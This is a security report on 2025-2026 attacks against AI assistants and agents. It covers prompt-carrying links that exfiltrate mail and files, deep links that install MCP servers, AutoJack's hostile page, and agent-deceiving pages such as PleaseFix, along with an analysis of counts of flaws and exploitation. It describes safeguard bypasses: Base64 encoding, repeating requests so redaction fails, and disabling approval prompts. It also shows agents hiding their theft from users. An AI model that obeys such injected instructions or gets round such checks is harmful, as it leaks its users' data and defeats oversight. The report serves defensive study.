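An agent that controls the whole screen might click Allow itself, particularly if the page includes a plausible reason to. That click may not be necessary, because the browser does not ask for permission before a main-frame navigation, such as when an agent follows a link straight to an address on its own computer.

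## 2025 and 2026: links that the agent itself opens or obeys

In 2025 and 2026, researchers found several assistants that would follow an instruction in a link to the assistant's own website as if the user had typed it. A browser's permission prompt does not stop such a link. Researchers also found links that changed an agent's settings, and pages that attacked a computer through the agent's own browser. Most of these attacks broke none of the rules that browsers enforce between sites.

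### Links that contain a prompt

Many assistants read a question from a query parameter in a link. The page can put the text in the input box and wait for the user to press Enter, or it can submit the text immediately. If it submits immediately, the assistant follows the instructions of whoever wrote the link, with the user's access to mail, files and past conversations. Checking the domain doesn't help, because the link leads to the assistant's real site. Passkeys don't help either, because the victim is already signed in.

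The security company LayerX found this weakness in Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in assistant. To the user, the link looked like a harmless question to the assistant. One parameter in the link held the attacker's prompt. An unrecognized value in another parameter made the assistant consult its memory of the user instead of searching the web.

Perplexity had a safeguard against sending out sensitive data. LayerX got around it with a prompt that instructed the assistant to encode the data in Base64 first, which anyone can reverse. In LayerX's tests, one link made the assistant copy the messages in a connected email account to the researchers' server, and another made it copy calendar invitations.

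LayerX reported the flaw on August 27, 2025. Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". That is hard to reconcile with the email test, in which a stranger's server received the user's messages. Neither LayerX's account nor The Hacker News (2025), which also reported Perplexity's verdict, describes a repair.

Varonis, another security company, found three flaws of this kind in Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes the first, which was in the consumer version. The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's site, which submitted the attacker's prompt as the page loaded. The prompt instructed Copilot to add the victim's data to a web address on the attacker's server and then fetch that address. The attacker could collect the data just by recording the addresses that Copilot requested.

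Copilot usually fetched an address only when it had a good reason, so Varonis disguised the request as a puzzle. Copilot also removed sensitive data from the addresses it fetched, but only the first time, so Varonis instructed it to do everything twice. In a test with a made-up secret phrase, Copilot removed the phrase from the first request but sent it with the second.

Each reply from the attacker's server contained the next instruction, so the link did not have to specify what to steal. The attacker could base new questions on earlier answers, and someone who inspected the link would see only the beginning of the attack. The attack continued after the user closed the Copilot tab. According to The Next Web, Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026.

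Reprompt did not affect the business version of Copilot, but a similar attack did. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how Varonis combined a prompt in a link with two conventional web flaws to steal one-time login codes, emails, meeting details and company files. Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, yet its severity score is only 6.5. The Next Web attributes the score to the required click, but that is only part of the reason, since the January takeover of OpenClaw also needed a click and scored 8.8. SearchLeak probably also scored lower because it let an attacker read data but not change it or run code.

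Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes the third flaw. The usual parameter only put the prompt in the input box, but an undocumented one also made Copilot run it. The researchers learned of the undocumented parameter by repeatedly asking Copilot why a link could not run a prompt by itself. In one reply, Copilot named the parameter and said that Microsoft had disabled it, but it still worked.

The prompt could then make Copilot search the victim's connected Gmail, Google Drive and calendar. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email with a password in plain text. Varonis also found that if a user asked Copilot to summarize a page containing hidden text, Copilot could save an instruction from that text to its memory and apply it in every later conversation. Changing the user's password did not remove the instruction. The user had to find it in the memory settings and delete it.

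Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on August 18, 2026. Varonis saw no sign that attackers had used CoSnitch. United Nations University lists it as CVE-2026-24301, with a severity score of 8.8.

Varonis advises users to read any prompt that a link has filled in before running it. That helps only if the page waits for the user to submit the prompt. Even then, an attacker can use the message containing the link to tell people to press Enter to continue, much as ClickFix attackers persuade people to paste a command. The attacker can also make the prompt long enough to push the harmful part out of view.

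### A link that built an agent

In June 2026, Zenity Labs, the research group of an AI security company, found that a link could create an agent inside a victim's ChatGPT account. OpenAI's Workspace Agents work with services such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive and can run on a schedule. Users make them by describing what they want to a builder assistant.

The builder accepted its first instruction from a query parameter and submitted it when the page loaded. The victim saw a link to chatgpt.com and, after clicking, a builder page that went to work by itself. Zenity called the attack AgentForger. The prompt in its link made these decisions:

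| Decision | Normal use | Zenity's attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | The user describes it | Follow instructions that the attacker sends by email |
| Which services it can use | The user connects them | Services the user had authorized earlier, such as Outlook, Gmail and Slack |
| Approval before it sends mail | Always ask | Never ask |
| Test run | The user tries the agent before publishing | The agent ran immediately, on the victim's real accounts |
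| When it runs | The user sets a schedule | Every five minutes |
| Publication | The user decides | Immediate |

The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so it kept working after the victim closed the page. The attacker could email it a new task at any time and receive the results by email. No consent screen appeared, because the victim had already authorized the services for ChatGPT. The attack worked only if the victim was signed in, had access to Workspace Agents and had connected at least one service.

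Zenity blames two design choices. The builder acted on text from a link without asking, and the same text could change the approval rules meant to restrain the agent. OpenClaw had a similar weakness in January, when the token that let someone use the agent also let them switch off its safety settings.

Zenity reported the flaw on June 4, and OpenAI fixed it on June 8, though Zenity does not explain how. Stopping links from submitting prompts would block this attack, but that alone would not prevent a prompt from switching off approvals, for example if a user pastes in an agent description from a website.

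Zenity calls the attack cross-site request forgery, as does SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw*. The name is reasonable, since the victim's browser does something the victim did not intend, but the usual defenses would have failed. The link only opened ChatGPT's own page, which then submitted the prompt. Any Origin header on the submission would have named ChatGPT's site, so an origin check would have accepted it. A secret token in the page would not have helped either, because ChatGPT's own page would have included the correct token when it submitted the prompt.

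### Links that install a tool

Some links, called deep links, open an installed program instead of a web page. A video-calling program can use one to join a meeting, and an agent can use one to add a tool. The operating system passes the address to the program, and the program's code determines what happens next.

Dive is a desktop program that connects a language model to MCP servers. Before version 0.13.0, a deep link could add an MCP server to Dive or replace an existing one without adequate confirmation. He and colleagues describe this flaw, CVE-2026-23523, as serious because Dive determines which servers the assistant trusts. An attacker who replaces a familiar server can receive whatever the assistant sends to it and control the replies. If a server runs as a child process, its configuration normally names the program to start, so an attacker who can write the configuration may also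 be able to run code.

Version 0.13.0 requires stronger confirmation before a deep link installs a server. He and colleagues recommend explicit approval for any such change, including those from imported files or automatic discovery. A browser often asks whether to open a program, but clicking yes doesn't mean the user has agreed to add a new tool. A useful prompt would show which program will start or which server will receive the data, and whether it replaces an existing one. Even this may not stop someone who believes they are installing a helpful tool.

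Origin validation does not apply to this attack because a deep link does not arrive as a web request. The program receives an address with no trustworthy record of which page supplied it.

### AutoJack: a hostile page in the agent's browser

An agent that browses the web can open a malicious link without its owner clicking anything. On June 18, 2026, Microsoft published AutoJack, an attack that used this to run a program on the agent's computer. The vulnerable software was AutoGen Studio, Microsoft's tool for building and testing agents. In the project's description, *AutoGen Studio*, Microsoft calls it a research prototype and warns against using it in production.

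For the test, Microsoft's researchers built a small agent that summarized web pages. A developer gave it the address of a malicious page, and the agent opened the page in a browser with no visible window. A script on the page connected over a WebSocket to AutoGen Studio, which was running on the same computer. Within seconds, the Windows calculator opened on the developer's desktop. An attacker could have started a harmful program the same way.

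Microsoft blames three faults:

- AutoGen Studio's list of allowed origins contained only `http://127.0.0.1` and `http://localhost`. Microsoft argues that this was no protection against a browser belonging to an agent on the same machine.
- The code that checked logins skipped all addresses used for MCP. Its developers expected the code that handled MCP connections to do its own check, but that code never did. An owner who switched on authentication therefore protected the rest of the program but not this part.
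- The WebSocket's address could contain the name of a program, and AutoGen Studio started whatever it named. The feature was meant for launching MCP servers, but nothing checked that the program was one.

The last of these resembles the 2025 flaw in MCP Inspector, whose proxy also ran a command taken from the request.

Once the browser had loaded the page, the script ran as it would in any browser, whether or not the language model obeyed anything on the page. A model trained to ignore hidden instructions would not have stopped it. The model's judgment mattered only earlier, when the agent decided whether to open the address. Microsoft suggests that an attacker could influence that decision with a comment on a legitimate news site, or simply get a user to request a summary of the page. Microsoft's filter for hidden instructions might catch the comment, but the company acknowledges that the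 filter does not stop the script.

Microsoft's developers fixed two of the faults in a change dated March 11, 2026. The WebSocket no longer takes the program's name from its address. Instead, the client first sends the settings in a separate request, AutoGen Studio stores them under a random session number, and the WebSocket accepts only stored session numbers. MCP addresses now also go through the normal login check.

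The login check does nothing if the owner runs AutoGen Studio without authentication. In that case, the repair probably depends on a hostile page being unable to send the settings or learn the session number. Microsoft advises other developers to keep a list of programs allowed to start as MCP servers, but its own repairs do not include one.

### Would the agent's browser have passed the origin check?

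Microsoft's account of the origin list does not make sense as written. Microsoft correctly says that a script's origin is "whatever the agent navigated to", but then says that the script's connection has an Origin header that satisfies the list. A browser that an agent controls normally sets this header as any other browser does. If the page comes from `http://attacker.example`, the header contains `http://attacker.example`, whichever computer the browser is on. A server that checked this against Microsoft's list would refuse the connection.

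It is the network address that the agent's browser shares with trusted programs, not the origin. OpenClaw's gateway confused the same two things in February. Yet Microsoft's demonstration worked, so something must have let the connection through. There are several possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Evidence | If it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The server never compared the header with the list | The connection code that Microsoft prints has no such comparison | A page in the developer's ordinary browser could have attacked too |
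| The test page came from the same computer | Microsoft calls the test a "controlled local proof of concept" | The same page on an attacker's server might have failed |
| The server compared only the beginning of the origin | The list has no port numbers, so an exact comparison would have rejected AutoGen Studio's own page | A site at `http://localhost.attacker.example` would have passed |
| The agent connected through a program other than a browser | Such a program can write any Origin header, and Microsoft mentions agents that run code | This would not explain the test, in which the script ran in a browser |

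It seems most likely that the origin of a WebSocket connection was never compared with the list. Microsoft classifies the flaw under the standard category "Missing Origin Validation in WebSockets", and neither of its fixes changes an origin check. The list may have controlled only CORS, which does not apply to WebSockets. But the code Microsoft published may be abridged, and the March change is summarized only as hardening the WebSocket.

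The Hacker News (2026) examined two packaged copies of the vulnerable code and confirmed that the code took the command from the request and did not authenticate the caller. It repeated Microsoft's explanation of the origin list but did not report testing it, so it is still unclear whether the server checked the header at all.

If the server ignored the Origin header, AutoJack was ordinary cross-site WebSocket hijacking, and the agent was only one way to deliver it. A developer who never let an agent browse could then still have lost control of their computer by clicking a link while AutoGen Studio was running. Microsoft says the origin list would have stopped that attack, but its published evidence does not establish this.

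### Whether a published package was vulnerable

Microsoft says the vulnerable feature "was never included" in a release on PyPI, the main distribution service for Python software. Its researchers downloaded the current stable version, 0.4.2.2, and found no trace of the feature in any of its 55 Python files. By this account, only developers who had built the program from its source code were exposed.

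The Hacker News disagrees, because it found the vulnerable code in two pre-release builds on PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2. The standard installer ignores pre-releases unless the user requests one, so most people who installed AutoGen Studio never had the flaw. Anyone who installed one of these builds was exposed. In June PyPI had no fixed version, so they had to get the corrected source code from GitHub.

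Microsoft's claim is true of the stable release but too broad. Its article presents the faulty login check as code from "the version on PyPI", yet that code refers to the MCP addresses that Microsoft could not find anywhere in version 0.4.2.2. The discrepancy would be explained if the code came from a pre-release build. Neither Microsoft nor The Hacker News reported any real attacks.

### Pages written to deceive an agent

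AutoJack used a script, so the page's appearance didn't matter, but a page can also attack an agent through what it displays. Some agents operate a computer much as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking buttons and copying text. MITRE's *AI Agent Clickbait* (AML.T0100) covers web content that tricks such agents into clicking, copying code or going to another page. MITRE writes that in the worst case, the agent copies malicious code and runs it on the user's computer.

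This is ClickFix with an agent as the victim. A person might wonder why a CAPTCHA requires a command, but an agent that treats the page's instructions as steps in its task may perform them. It may also already have a command line open. MITRE's D3FEND entry does not yet connect the technique to any part of a computer system that a defense could protect.

Zenity demonstrated something similar in Comet and named it PleaseFix, after ClickFix. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* describes two versions. In one, the attacker sends a calendar invitation containing instructions for the agent. When the user asks the agent to accept the invitation, the agent also reads files on the computer and sends them to the attacker, then gives the user the expected reply. In the other, the agent uses the user's password manager, which it has permission to operate, and gives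 the attacker a password or control of the whole account.

Help Net Security calls the file theft a "0-click" attack. The victim clicks no malicious link but must give the agent a routine task involving the invitation. Perplexity fixed the underlying problem in the browser before Zenity published its findings.

PleaseFix only partly fits MITRE's technique, because the instructions came in an invitation rather than on a deceptive page, and the agent read files rather than running malicious code. But it shows an agent following a stranger's instructions and using its owner's files and passwords to do so.

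Help Net Security gives no success rate, which makes the danger hard to judge. A script that exploits a missing origin check should work nearly every time on a vulnerable version. But a language model may follow a hidden instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next, and the result can change with the model, the task and the wording. A successful demonstration therefore shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it works. An attacker who can easily try many agents may be satisfied with a low rate.

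### What separation adds

An origin check cannot help if the agent has been deceived, because the agent then makes the request as a trusted program. If it uses a command-line tool, there may be no Origin header to check. If it clicks a button on the owner's control page, the header correctly names that page. Authentication cannot help either, because the agent presents a token that its owner gave it. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, meaning that it has been tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority.

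Separation instead limits what a deceived agent can reach. Microsoft recommends running the agent's browsing under a different user account, in a container or in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. These options differ more than Microsoft's list suggests:

| Where the agent runs | Can its browser reach a service on the owner's loopback address? | Can it read the owner's files? |
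|---|---|---|
| The owner's account, with a separate browser profile | Yes | Yes, if the agent has file access |
| A separate user account on the same computer | Usually yes | Only files that the owner's account shares |
| A container or virtual machine with its own network | Usually not | Only folders that the owner shares |
| A separate computer | No | Only files that the owner shares |

All user accounts on a computer normally share one loopback address, so moving the agent's browser to another account would not by itself have stopped AutoJack. The calculator would still have opened under the account running AutoGen Studio. A separate account is more useful if the service also requires a secret token. For example, Claude Code's editor extension keeps its token in a file on the owner's disk. An agent in another account could connect to the extension's port but could not read the token if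 the file's permissions blocked other accounts.

A container or virtual machine usually has its own loopback address, so a page in the agent's browser that contacts 127.0.0.1 reaches only programs inside the same container or virtual machine. This protection disappears if the owner runs the container on the host computer's network. It also fails if a service on the host listens on all network interfaces, because the page can then reach it through the host's other addresses. Running the agent on a separate computer has a similar weakness, because that computer can still contact the router, the printer and any service open to other machines on the home network.

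The privileged service can also run under its own account. Microsoft recommends giving AutoGen Studio few permissions, so that a program started by an attacker can't read the developer's everyday files. For brief experiments, it suggests Windows Sandbox, a temporary copy of Windows that disappears when the user closes it. It also recommends a firewall rule that blocks other computers from AutoGen Studio's port. This is sensible but would not have affected AutoJack, because the agent's browser was on the same computer.

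Putting an agent on its own computer does little to protect the online accounts it can use. The AgentForger agent ran on OpenAI's servers and never touched the victim's laptop, but it could read and send the victim's mail. Isolating an agent like this means giving it its own mailbox, or access to a single folder instead of a whole drive. Varonis advises people to connect only the services they actively use.

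Zenity points out that AgentForger combined untrusted input, access to private data and a way to send data out. An owner can prevent this kind of theft by denying an agent any one of the three, but each is often part of its job. An assistant that answers email needs to read strangers' messages, look things up in the owner's files and send replies. The owner could let one agent read web pages without access to accounts and another use the accounts without browsing. But if the browsing agent passes its findings on as ordinary text, a malicious page may be able to insert an instruction into that text, and the agent with the accounts may follow it.

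## Flaws counted and attacks seen by December 2026

Nearly all the attacks on agents described so far were researchers' demonstrations. To judge the danger to ordinary users, readers would want to know how many such flaws exist, how many installations are exposed to them, and how many installations attackers have broken into through a link. Reports often present a figure for one of these as a figure for another.

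### OpenClaw's 470 advisories

Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, classified the 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026. An advisory is a notice that describes a flaw and usually its fix. The gateway's WebSocket interface had 121 advisories (25.7%), more than any other part of the program. It also had the most serious ones, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. The code that connects OpenClaw to messaging apps had 119.

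The paper does not count the flaws that a web page could exploit. The 121 is a poor substitute because it includes gateway flaws unrelated to browsers, such as those that let a logged-in user do more than their role permits, and leaves out web flaws placed in other categories. For example, the paper puts missing protection against cross-site request forgery in OpenClaw's browser tools under tool dispatch.

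At least four OpenClaw flaws from these months could be exploited from a web page: the one-click takeover, ClawJacked, the gap in trusted-proxy mode and the forged requests to the agent's browser. Finding the full number would mean reading all 470 advisories, because the paper's descriptions are not always reliable on this point. For example, it cites the advisory for the one-click takeover by a shortened identifier, but its description better fits a related flaw in one of the agent's tools, which OpenClaw fixed about two weeks later. Anyone who searched the paper for attacks by web pages would therefore miss the one-click takeover, which is the best-known one.

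### How attention affects the count

The advisories came in three waves:

| Period in 2026 | Advisories | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 to February 16 | 73 | 4.3 |
| February 17 to 28 | 150 | 12.5 |
| March 1 to April 15 | 247 | 5.4 |

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 602 by May 15. If both teams counted the same way, the total rose by 132 in a month, or 4.4 a day.

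The threefold rise in reported OpenClaw flaws in mid-February likely reflects closer scrutiny rather than a sudden decline in the code. The first wave of reports came from a coordinated audit, and more people probably started looking for flaws afterwards. Suwansathit and colleagues note that the program became famous before it had a mature process for handling reports. The ranking of its parts by number of advisories also changed. In a February snapshot of 190 advisories, the filter for shell commands had the most, with 46, and the gateway had 40. By April, the gateway's total had tripled and the filter had fallen to third.

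The total also depends on what counts as one flaw. Thirteen of the 470 advisories record the same mistake in different messaging apps, where OpenClaw recognized an approved sender by a name the sender could change. A single advisory covers all three faults behind ClawJacked. *ASTELD* reports that public trackers listed just over 100 OpenClaw advisories by April, less than a quarter of the number in the other analysis. It describes nine new entries in four days in March as the peak, but the fuller count averaged more than nine a day in late February.

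Better tools would raise the count further. Zhang and colleagues wrote detection rules based on 229 OpenClaw advisories and tested them on 217 later ones. The code scanner Semgrep detected 21.7% of the later flaws with its standard commercial rules and 66.8% with the new ones. A second scanner, CodeQL, improved from 13.8% to 75.1%. Adapting these rules to a less famous agent might well reveal unreported flaws. But the rules raised many false alarms when the team tried them on current code, so a person still has to check the results.

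A short list of advisories is weak evidence that an agent is safe. Cline has had far less scrutiny than OpenClaw, yet its Kanban server had no origin check or password.

### The 24 MCP flaws

He and colleagues tried to count the flaws in software that uses the Model Context Protocol. They searched the public CVE records from January 2025 to February 2026 for "MCP" or the full name and found 119. Removing duplicates and invalid entries left 108. In 72 of these, "MCP" meant something else, such as a chip component or part of the Linux kernel. They then dropped eight records that mentioned the protocol only in passing and four that were incomplete or unconfirmed, which left 24.

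To check this filtering, two people reviewed 30 of the excluded records. The paper says they agreed that every exclusion was right, but it also gives their rate of agreement as 96.7%, or 29 out of 30. The check could only catch records that the team had wrongly excluded, not flaws that the search had missed.

Of the 24 flaws, 14 are critical and seven are high severity, together 87.5% of the total. MCP servers often have access to files and databases, so a mistake in one can do a lot of damage. But people also have more reason to request a CVE number for a serious flaw than for a trivial one. He and colleagues warn against reading much into the percentage because the sample is small and depends on public disclosures.

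Two of the 24 flaws involve DNS rebinding, one in the TypeScript kit and one in Playwright's MCP server. A third, in Dive, also starts with a link. Most of the rest are older kinds of programming error, such as passing a caller's text to a shell command without checking it.

The two rebinding cases understate how often web pages could reach MCP software. The dataset omits the flaw in MCP Inspector, even though the paper discusses that flaw elsewhere and claims to have kept every known high-severity case. It also omits the flaws in Claude Code's editor extensions and the Python kit. Adding these three would raise the count from two of 24 flaws to five of 27. The true share could be higher or lower, because the search may also have missed other kinds of flaws.

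The dates also need care, because 20 of the 24 records give only a year and the researchers' software turned each of these into January 1. The paper shows 14 disclosures in January 2025, seven in January 2026 and only three in between. The researchers acknowledge that the first peak is an artifact, but the paper treats the second as a clear burst, even though at least six of its seven entries must have been dated the same way. Disclosures probably did increase, since the data ends in February and seven in two months is a faster pace than 17 in the whole of 2025. However, the year-only records don't show which month the disclosures came in, and more people were looking for flaws by then.

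### Installations that a scan can see

Published counts of OpenClaw installations on the internet range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. In January 2026, a researcher found hundreds of open control pages. Zhang and colleagues cite work that found tens of thousands of installations exposed to remote code execution. *ASTELD* repeats figures of more than 500,000 installations facing the internet, more than 30,000 at risk and more than 15,000 exploitable.

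The figures differ partly because OpenClaw spread very quickly after January and partly because they measure different things. A scanner can usually detect that an address appears to host OpenClaw, but it needs more information to determine whether that copy requires a password or has a particular flaw. *ASTELD* reports that about 3% of the installations facing the internet were exploitable.

The figure of 500,000 is hard to reconcile with other evidence. It exceeds the University of Hong Kong's February estimate of all OpenClaw users, and according to depthfirst, most users kept the gateway where a scan cannot reach it. The number of users may have grown several times over, or the total may include every address the scans ever found. A home connection's address can change many times, so such a total would count some installations repeatedly. Decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers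 would also inflate it.

Even a perfect scan would measure only the risk of direct attack from outside. The one-click takeover worked against gateways that accepted connections only from the computer they ran on, which a scan from the internet can't detect. If an owner closes the port to the internet, the gateway no longer appears in the scan, but it remains vulnerable to a malicious link until the owner installs the update.

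The number of people that link could have affected depends on how many ran a vulnerable version, how many of them had signed in to the control page in their browser, and how many would open the attacker's page. Nobody has published a count of people who met the first two conditions, and the third can only be estimated from phishing trials on other groups of people. As a made-up example, if 100,000 people met the first two conditions and all received a link, the hospital trial's click rates of 1.8–30.8% would mean 1,800 to 30,800 takeovers.

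An attacker can't scan for people whose gateways are hidden, so they would have to send the link very widely or put it where OpenClaw users gather, such as a discussion forum or a page that offers skills.

### Langflow, the best candidate for a real attack

Langflow is an open-source program in which people build AI agents and workflows by connecting blocks on a screen. Researchers at Obsidian Security found a flaw in it, CVE-2025-34291, that could give an attacker control of the server after someone opened a malicious page. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34291 Detail*, it affects versions up to 1.6.9 and has a severity score of 9.4. The attack works like this:

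1. A user who is logged in to Langflow opens the attacker's page.
2. A script on the page has the browser ask Langflow for new login tokens. Langflow had marked its cookie as one that browsers may send with requests from other sites, so the browser includes it.
3. Langflow's CORS settings allow every site to read its replies, so the script can read the new tokens.
4. The attacker uses a token to log in as the user and runs code through a feature that Langflow provides for that purpose.

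The same-origin policy applied here, unlike in the WebSocket attacks on OpenClaw and Cline. It would have kept the script from reading the tokens, but Langflow's default settings turned off that protection.

*CVE-2025-34291 Exploited in the Wild* (2026), by the security company CrowdSec, reports active exploitation starting January 23, 2026. CrowdSec collects data on attacks from a network of participating servers. All the IP addresses it saw belonged to home internet connections. CrowdSec concludes that they were the victims' own, since in this attack the victim's browser contacts Langflow.

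That is plausible, but criminals often route their traffic through hijacked home devices to hide where it comes from, so a direct probe for the flaw could also arrive from a home address. The Origin header might help distinguish the two, because a victim's browser would put the attacker's site in it, while a scanning program could leave it out or write anything. CrowdSec does not report what the requests contained.

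CrowdSec infers a professional operation with many victims, though it says it cannot confirm the scale of the attacks. Its tracking page, *Langflow* (2025), lists only 20 addresses, which is weak evidence of a large campaign. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) covers another Langflow flaw, which lets anyone who can reach the server read its files with a single request. CrowdSec counted 275 addresses trying to exploit that flaw in less than two weeks of August 2026, and called the exploitation limited. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because an address may represent a victim in the first count and an attacker in the second.

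CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the Langflow flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on May 21, 2026, and gave federal agencies until June 4 to deal with it. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-34291 (GCVE-0-2025-34291)*, an entry in a European database, includes CISA's assessment that exploitation is active but that attackers cannot fully automate it, which makes sense because the attack needs a victim to open a page. On May 29, CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026) also warned of active exploitation.

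The US entry and the Singapore alert are good reason to update Langflow, but they add little about how the attacks happened, and neither describes a victim or a malicious page. Both may rest partly on CrowdSec's observations, in which case they are not independent confirmation.

Two other reports could easily be misread as evidence of attacks through links. Obsidian Security's *CVE-2025-34291* mentions a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, that spread through Langflow. The botnet's operators used an earlier flaw, CVE-2025-3248, which let them send code straight to the server. Oasis Security's *Multi-Stage Cyber Campaign Targeting Middle Eastern Critical Sectors* (2026) describes a group whose methods resemble those of MuddyWater, a known espionage group. (It is unclear whether this is the same Oasis Security that found ClawJacked.) The attackers scanned more than 12,000 systems for at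 least five flaws, including CVE-2025-34291, and stole passport and payroll records from an Egyptian aviation organization.

The report names password guessing against webmail as a primary way in, and does not show that the Langflow flaw played any part in the theft. The attackers could have found a vulnerable Langflow server by scanning, but to use this flaw they would still have had to get one of the server's users to open a page.

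Chrome's permission prompt for local addresses would not have helped the victims CrowdSec describes if their Langflow servers had public addresses. If Langflow ran on the user's own computer, an up-to-date Chrome would already have shown this prompt in January, because the attack used ordinary web requests rather than a WebSocket.

### OpenClaw's one-click flaw and the malicious skills

Most of the public evidence for CVE-2026-25253, OpenClaw's one-click takeover flaw, comes from researchers' demonstrations. Attackers could have used the published exploit code, but showing that they did would require further evidence, such as an affected computer or captured traffic.

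Descriptions of the flaw sometimes blur this distinction. *ASTELD* lists it among "vulnerabilities and abuse cases", next to a campaign called ClawHavoc, and later calls them all incidents. ClawHavoc was a real attack on OpenClaw's users, but it relied on malicious skills. Koi Security first identified 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 in OpenClaw's marketplace, or about 12%, and later reporting put the total at 1,184. These counts don't show how many people installed a malicious skill.

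Some of the malicious skills did use links in the older way, to trick a person into following them. Suwansathit and colleagues examined one that posed as a tool for financial data. Its instructions claimed that the user had to install another program first. Windows users got a link to a file on GitHub, and Mac users got a link to a page with a command to paste into the terminal. The Mac version is ClickFix, except that the agent passes on the attacker's instructions. A user who would distrust a strange website might accept the same request from their own agent.

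The paper's summary says this attack ran entirely within the language model's context, but the paper also reports that the user had to run the downloaded program or the command. The skill needed no flaw in the gateway, and an origin check would not have stopped it.

Attackers have easier ways to reach OpenClaw users than malicious links, which may help explain why there are so few confirmed attacks through origin flaws. They can publish a skill and wait for people to install it, or scan for gateways left open. To use a malicious link, an attacker has to find people who run a vulnerable version and get them to open a page. Malicious links would become more attractive as owners closed their ports and the marketplace removed malicious skills.

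### Why attacks through a browser leave few traces

In most network attacks, the server's logs show an address that investigators can block or compare with other incidents. When the attack goes through a victim's browser, the logs show the victim's address instead. If the agent runs on the same computer as the browser, the logs show only 127.0.0.1, and network equipment can't record the traffic between the two.

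The browser's history may show a visit to a page that the attacker has since changed or removed. The agent's records may show only a valid login and a shell command. A victim might notice the theft only weeks later, when someone uses a stolen key from another country, and by then there may be no evidence that it began with a link.

Honeypots, the decoy servers researchers use to observe attackers, are also badly suited to detecting these attacks. An ordinary honeypot waits for outside connections and has no user who reads email and clicks on links, so a malicious page has no browser through which to attack it. Similarly, CrowdSec's network can record a victim's browser contacting a participating Langflow server, but not an attack on a copy that runs privately on a developer's laptop.

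The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that attacks are rare. It is some evidence against very large campaigns, because if thousands of people had lost keys and messages at once, some of them would probably have traced the losses to a common cause. It is much weaker evidence against attacks in which someone sends a link to a few chosen developers.

Makers of agents could improve the evidence on attacks with little effort by having their servers record the Origin header of each connection, including those they refuse. A server's owner could then see that a page from an unfamiliar site had tried to connect. Cline's Kanban server kept no such record.

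Researchers could also open suspicious links in a browser on a computer with a decoy gateway and record what the pages try to contact. Van Ieperen's crawl of popular websites came close to this, but a better test would start with the links that mail filters and chat services have already caught.
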